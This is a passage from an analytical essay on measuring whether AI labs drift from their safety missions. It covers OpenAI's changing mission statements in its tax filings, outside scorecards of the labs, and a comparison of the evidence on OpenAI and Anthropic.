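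The share of computing power that a lab gives to safety research would be a better measure of drift, because every team at a lab wants computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that much. Outsiders learned this from unnamed insiders, because OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power its safety teams get.

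Even an accurate figure for safety spending needs interpretation. Suppose a lab's safety spending rises from $50 million out of $500 million to $300 million out of $10 billion. It has grown sixfold, but its share of the total has dropped from 10% to 3%. The amount better measures how much the lab contributes to safety research in general, but the share matters more if each new product creates its own risks, which is closer to the labs' situation. A lab also has some choice in what it counts as safety spending, because work such as training a model to follow instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

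Profit forgone is the best indicator in principle because it measures what the lab gives up:

profit forgone = profit expected from the most lucrative choice − profit expected from the choice it made

If a lab delays a product that would have earned $3 billion this quarter but expects to recover $2.5 billion later, it has given up $500 million. The sacrifice depends on the lab's forecast at the time, so a refusal that unexpectedly wins customers still counts, but if the lab expected to win them, the refusal was marketing. Outsiders almost never see these forecasts, so they usually have to guess from the size of a contract or the length of a delay.

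### OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings

American charities describe their mission in a public tax return each year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page collects OpenAI's returns. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in them.

| Filing for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
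|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to spread the benefits widely and evenly; and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | Dropped the sentence about belonging to a larger community and sharing its plans |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
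| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself rather than help the world to do so |
| 2022 and 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" |

These six versions amount to five changes, not the six in the headline of Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The article also says that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but OpenAI added that word only for 2022, although every filing through 2023 did refer to safe AI. The difference matters for choosing a baseline, because a comparison with the 2022 text shows that OpenAI dropped a recent addition, while the 2016 text shows that it dropped an aim it had stated from the start.

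The timing gives some support to Ebrahim, who takes the loss of "safely" as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring, so the form covers 2024 but gives the new structure's mission statement. But the same return still includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity" where it describes the nonprofit's AI activities. Someone trying to remove safety from the record would probably have deleted "safely" there too.

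Fried told Gioino that dropping the word "safely" was "not that consequential", because the state attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps a veto on safety questions. He is mostly right about this word, because a settlement that California can enforce in court protects the public better than a word on a tax form, provided the Foundation uses its powers.

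His argument doesn't cover the line about financial return, which OpenAI had kept in every earlier revision. The settlement replaces that line only for safety and security; on other matters, directors may weigh shareholders' interests. OpenAI had started taking investors' money and selling its models long before it removed the line, so its filings reflected the change in its finances about five years late. It added the word "safely" in the filing for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. Someone who read only the mission statement would have thought OpenAI was becoming more careful just as its largest commercial product appeared.

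The sentence about openness is a better example of an early warning. OpenAI dropped it from its filing for 2018, submitted in 2019 at the earliest, and stopped publishing its main methods in 2023. Willison also looked for equivalent documents from Anthropic, which isn't a charity and doesn't file such a return, but found them much less interesting.

### Scorecards and their authors

A scorecard combines several indicators into a grade. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners, graded OpenAI a year after its settlement with the attorneys general. The settlement is a strong baseline because it is dated and specific, and readers can check most of the claims against it. But it is a baseline only for compliance, and OpenAI could meet every condition and still have drifted from what it promised in 2015.

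Another weakness of the method is that the campaigners had already written to California's attorney general to criticize OpenAI's board. They also say at the outset that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first. Christiano joined the Foundation's board before the deadline, but they described this as the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move. They probably wouldn't have given the appointment a good grade whatever its date.

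They also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But by their own account, the closures took place over about two years, and OpenAI broke up two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. Closing a team can also mean moving its members elsewhere, so the number of people and amount of computing devoted to safety work would be better evidence. They also grade only OpenAI, though they report that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic as well.

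Opponents have a reason to look hard for breaches, and their individual findings may still be true. A reader can use those findings without accepting the grade.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathers public documents and answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to give each company letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and xAI a D, and no company scored above a D on its plans for preventing AI from threatening humanity's existence.

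This is a better method for comparing labs, but it measures how careful they are now rather than how far they have moved from their founding purposes. A lab that never promised caution could get an F without drifting. The grades are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025, but the institute had cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, which may explain part of the rise. The index also gives credit for published policies, which a company may not follow.

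The Future of Life Institute has interests of its own. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so low grades help its case for regulation. Musk, whose company xAI competes with the other labs the institute grades, provided much of its early research funding. The low grade for xAI suggests that he hasn't received favorable treatment in return. The outside panel also helps guard against bias, although the institute chooses the experts and the questions.

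If graders subtract points for each safety incident a lab discloses, the lab that looks hardest for its own failures will score worst. OpenAI, for example, would lose points for the several other incidents it disclosed after the Hugging Face attack. A fairer scorecard would give credit for disclosure, and graders would set the criteria for each grade before collecting evidence and apply them to every lab.

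### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The public evidence on the two labs is uneven. This table uses each lab's own founding promises as the baseline.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | Five changes; openness, financial freedom and safety gone from the statement | No comparable yearly record |
| Costly promises | Cap on investors' returns removed; nonprofit control kept in a narrower form | General promise to pause dropped; limits on military use kept |
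| Safety's share of spending or computing | **Cannot be observed** | **Cannot be observed** |
| Publication | Main methods secret since 2023, despite an early promise | No founding promise to break |
| Lobbying | Opposed SB 1047; later asked for a stronger SB 53 | Cautiously favorable to SB 1047 after changes; endorsed SB 53 |
| Profit forgone | Safety committee asked for delays; **cost cannot be observed** | Refused Pentagon's terms and delayed a training run; **cost mostly cannot be observed** |
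| Public-company reporting | None yet | Total research costs, supplier contracts, directors' conflicts of interest |

The table contains more evidence against OpenAI, partly because OpenAI promised more in 2015 and has left more records. It has filed tax returns as a charity, and Musk's lawsuit made its founders' emails public. Anthropic is younger and has never had to produce comparable documents, so its short list of known changes is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic has kept to its mission.

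Anthropic's listing has started to close this gap. Its prospectus separated the cost of computing for customers from that for research and future models, a split outsiders could not see before. As a listed company, it must also report its finances every quarter and disclose important dealings with its directors and large shareholders. Its first annual report should appear by the spring of 2027. The section on executive pay will be worth reading, because bonuses tied to revenue alone would show that the board wants managers to put revenue first.

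These rules exist to inform investors, so they leave out much of what an observer of drift needs. Anthropic has to report what it spends on research, but not how much of that goes to safety. Investors can sue over misleading statements in its filings, which gives the company a reason to be accurate about safety there, but also to be vague. OpenAI will have to follow the same rules once it lists, and its Foundation will still file a charity's tax return. Outsiders can then check what the company tells investors against what the nonprofit tells the tax authority.
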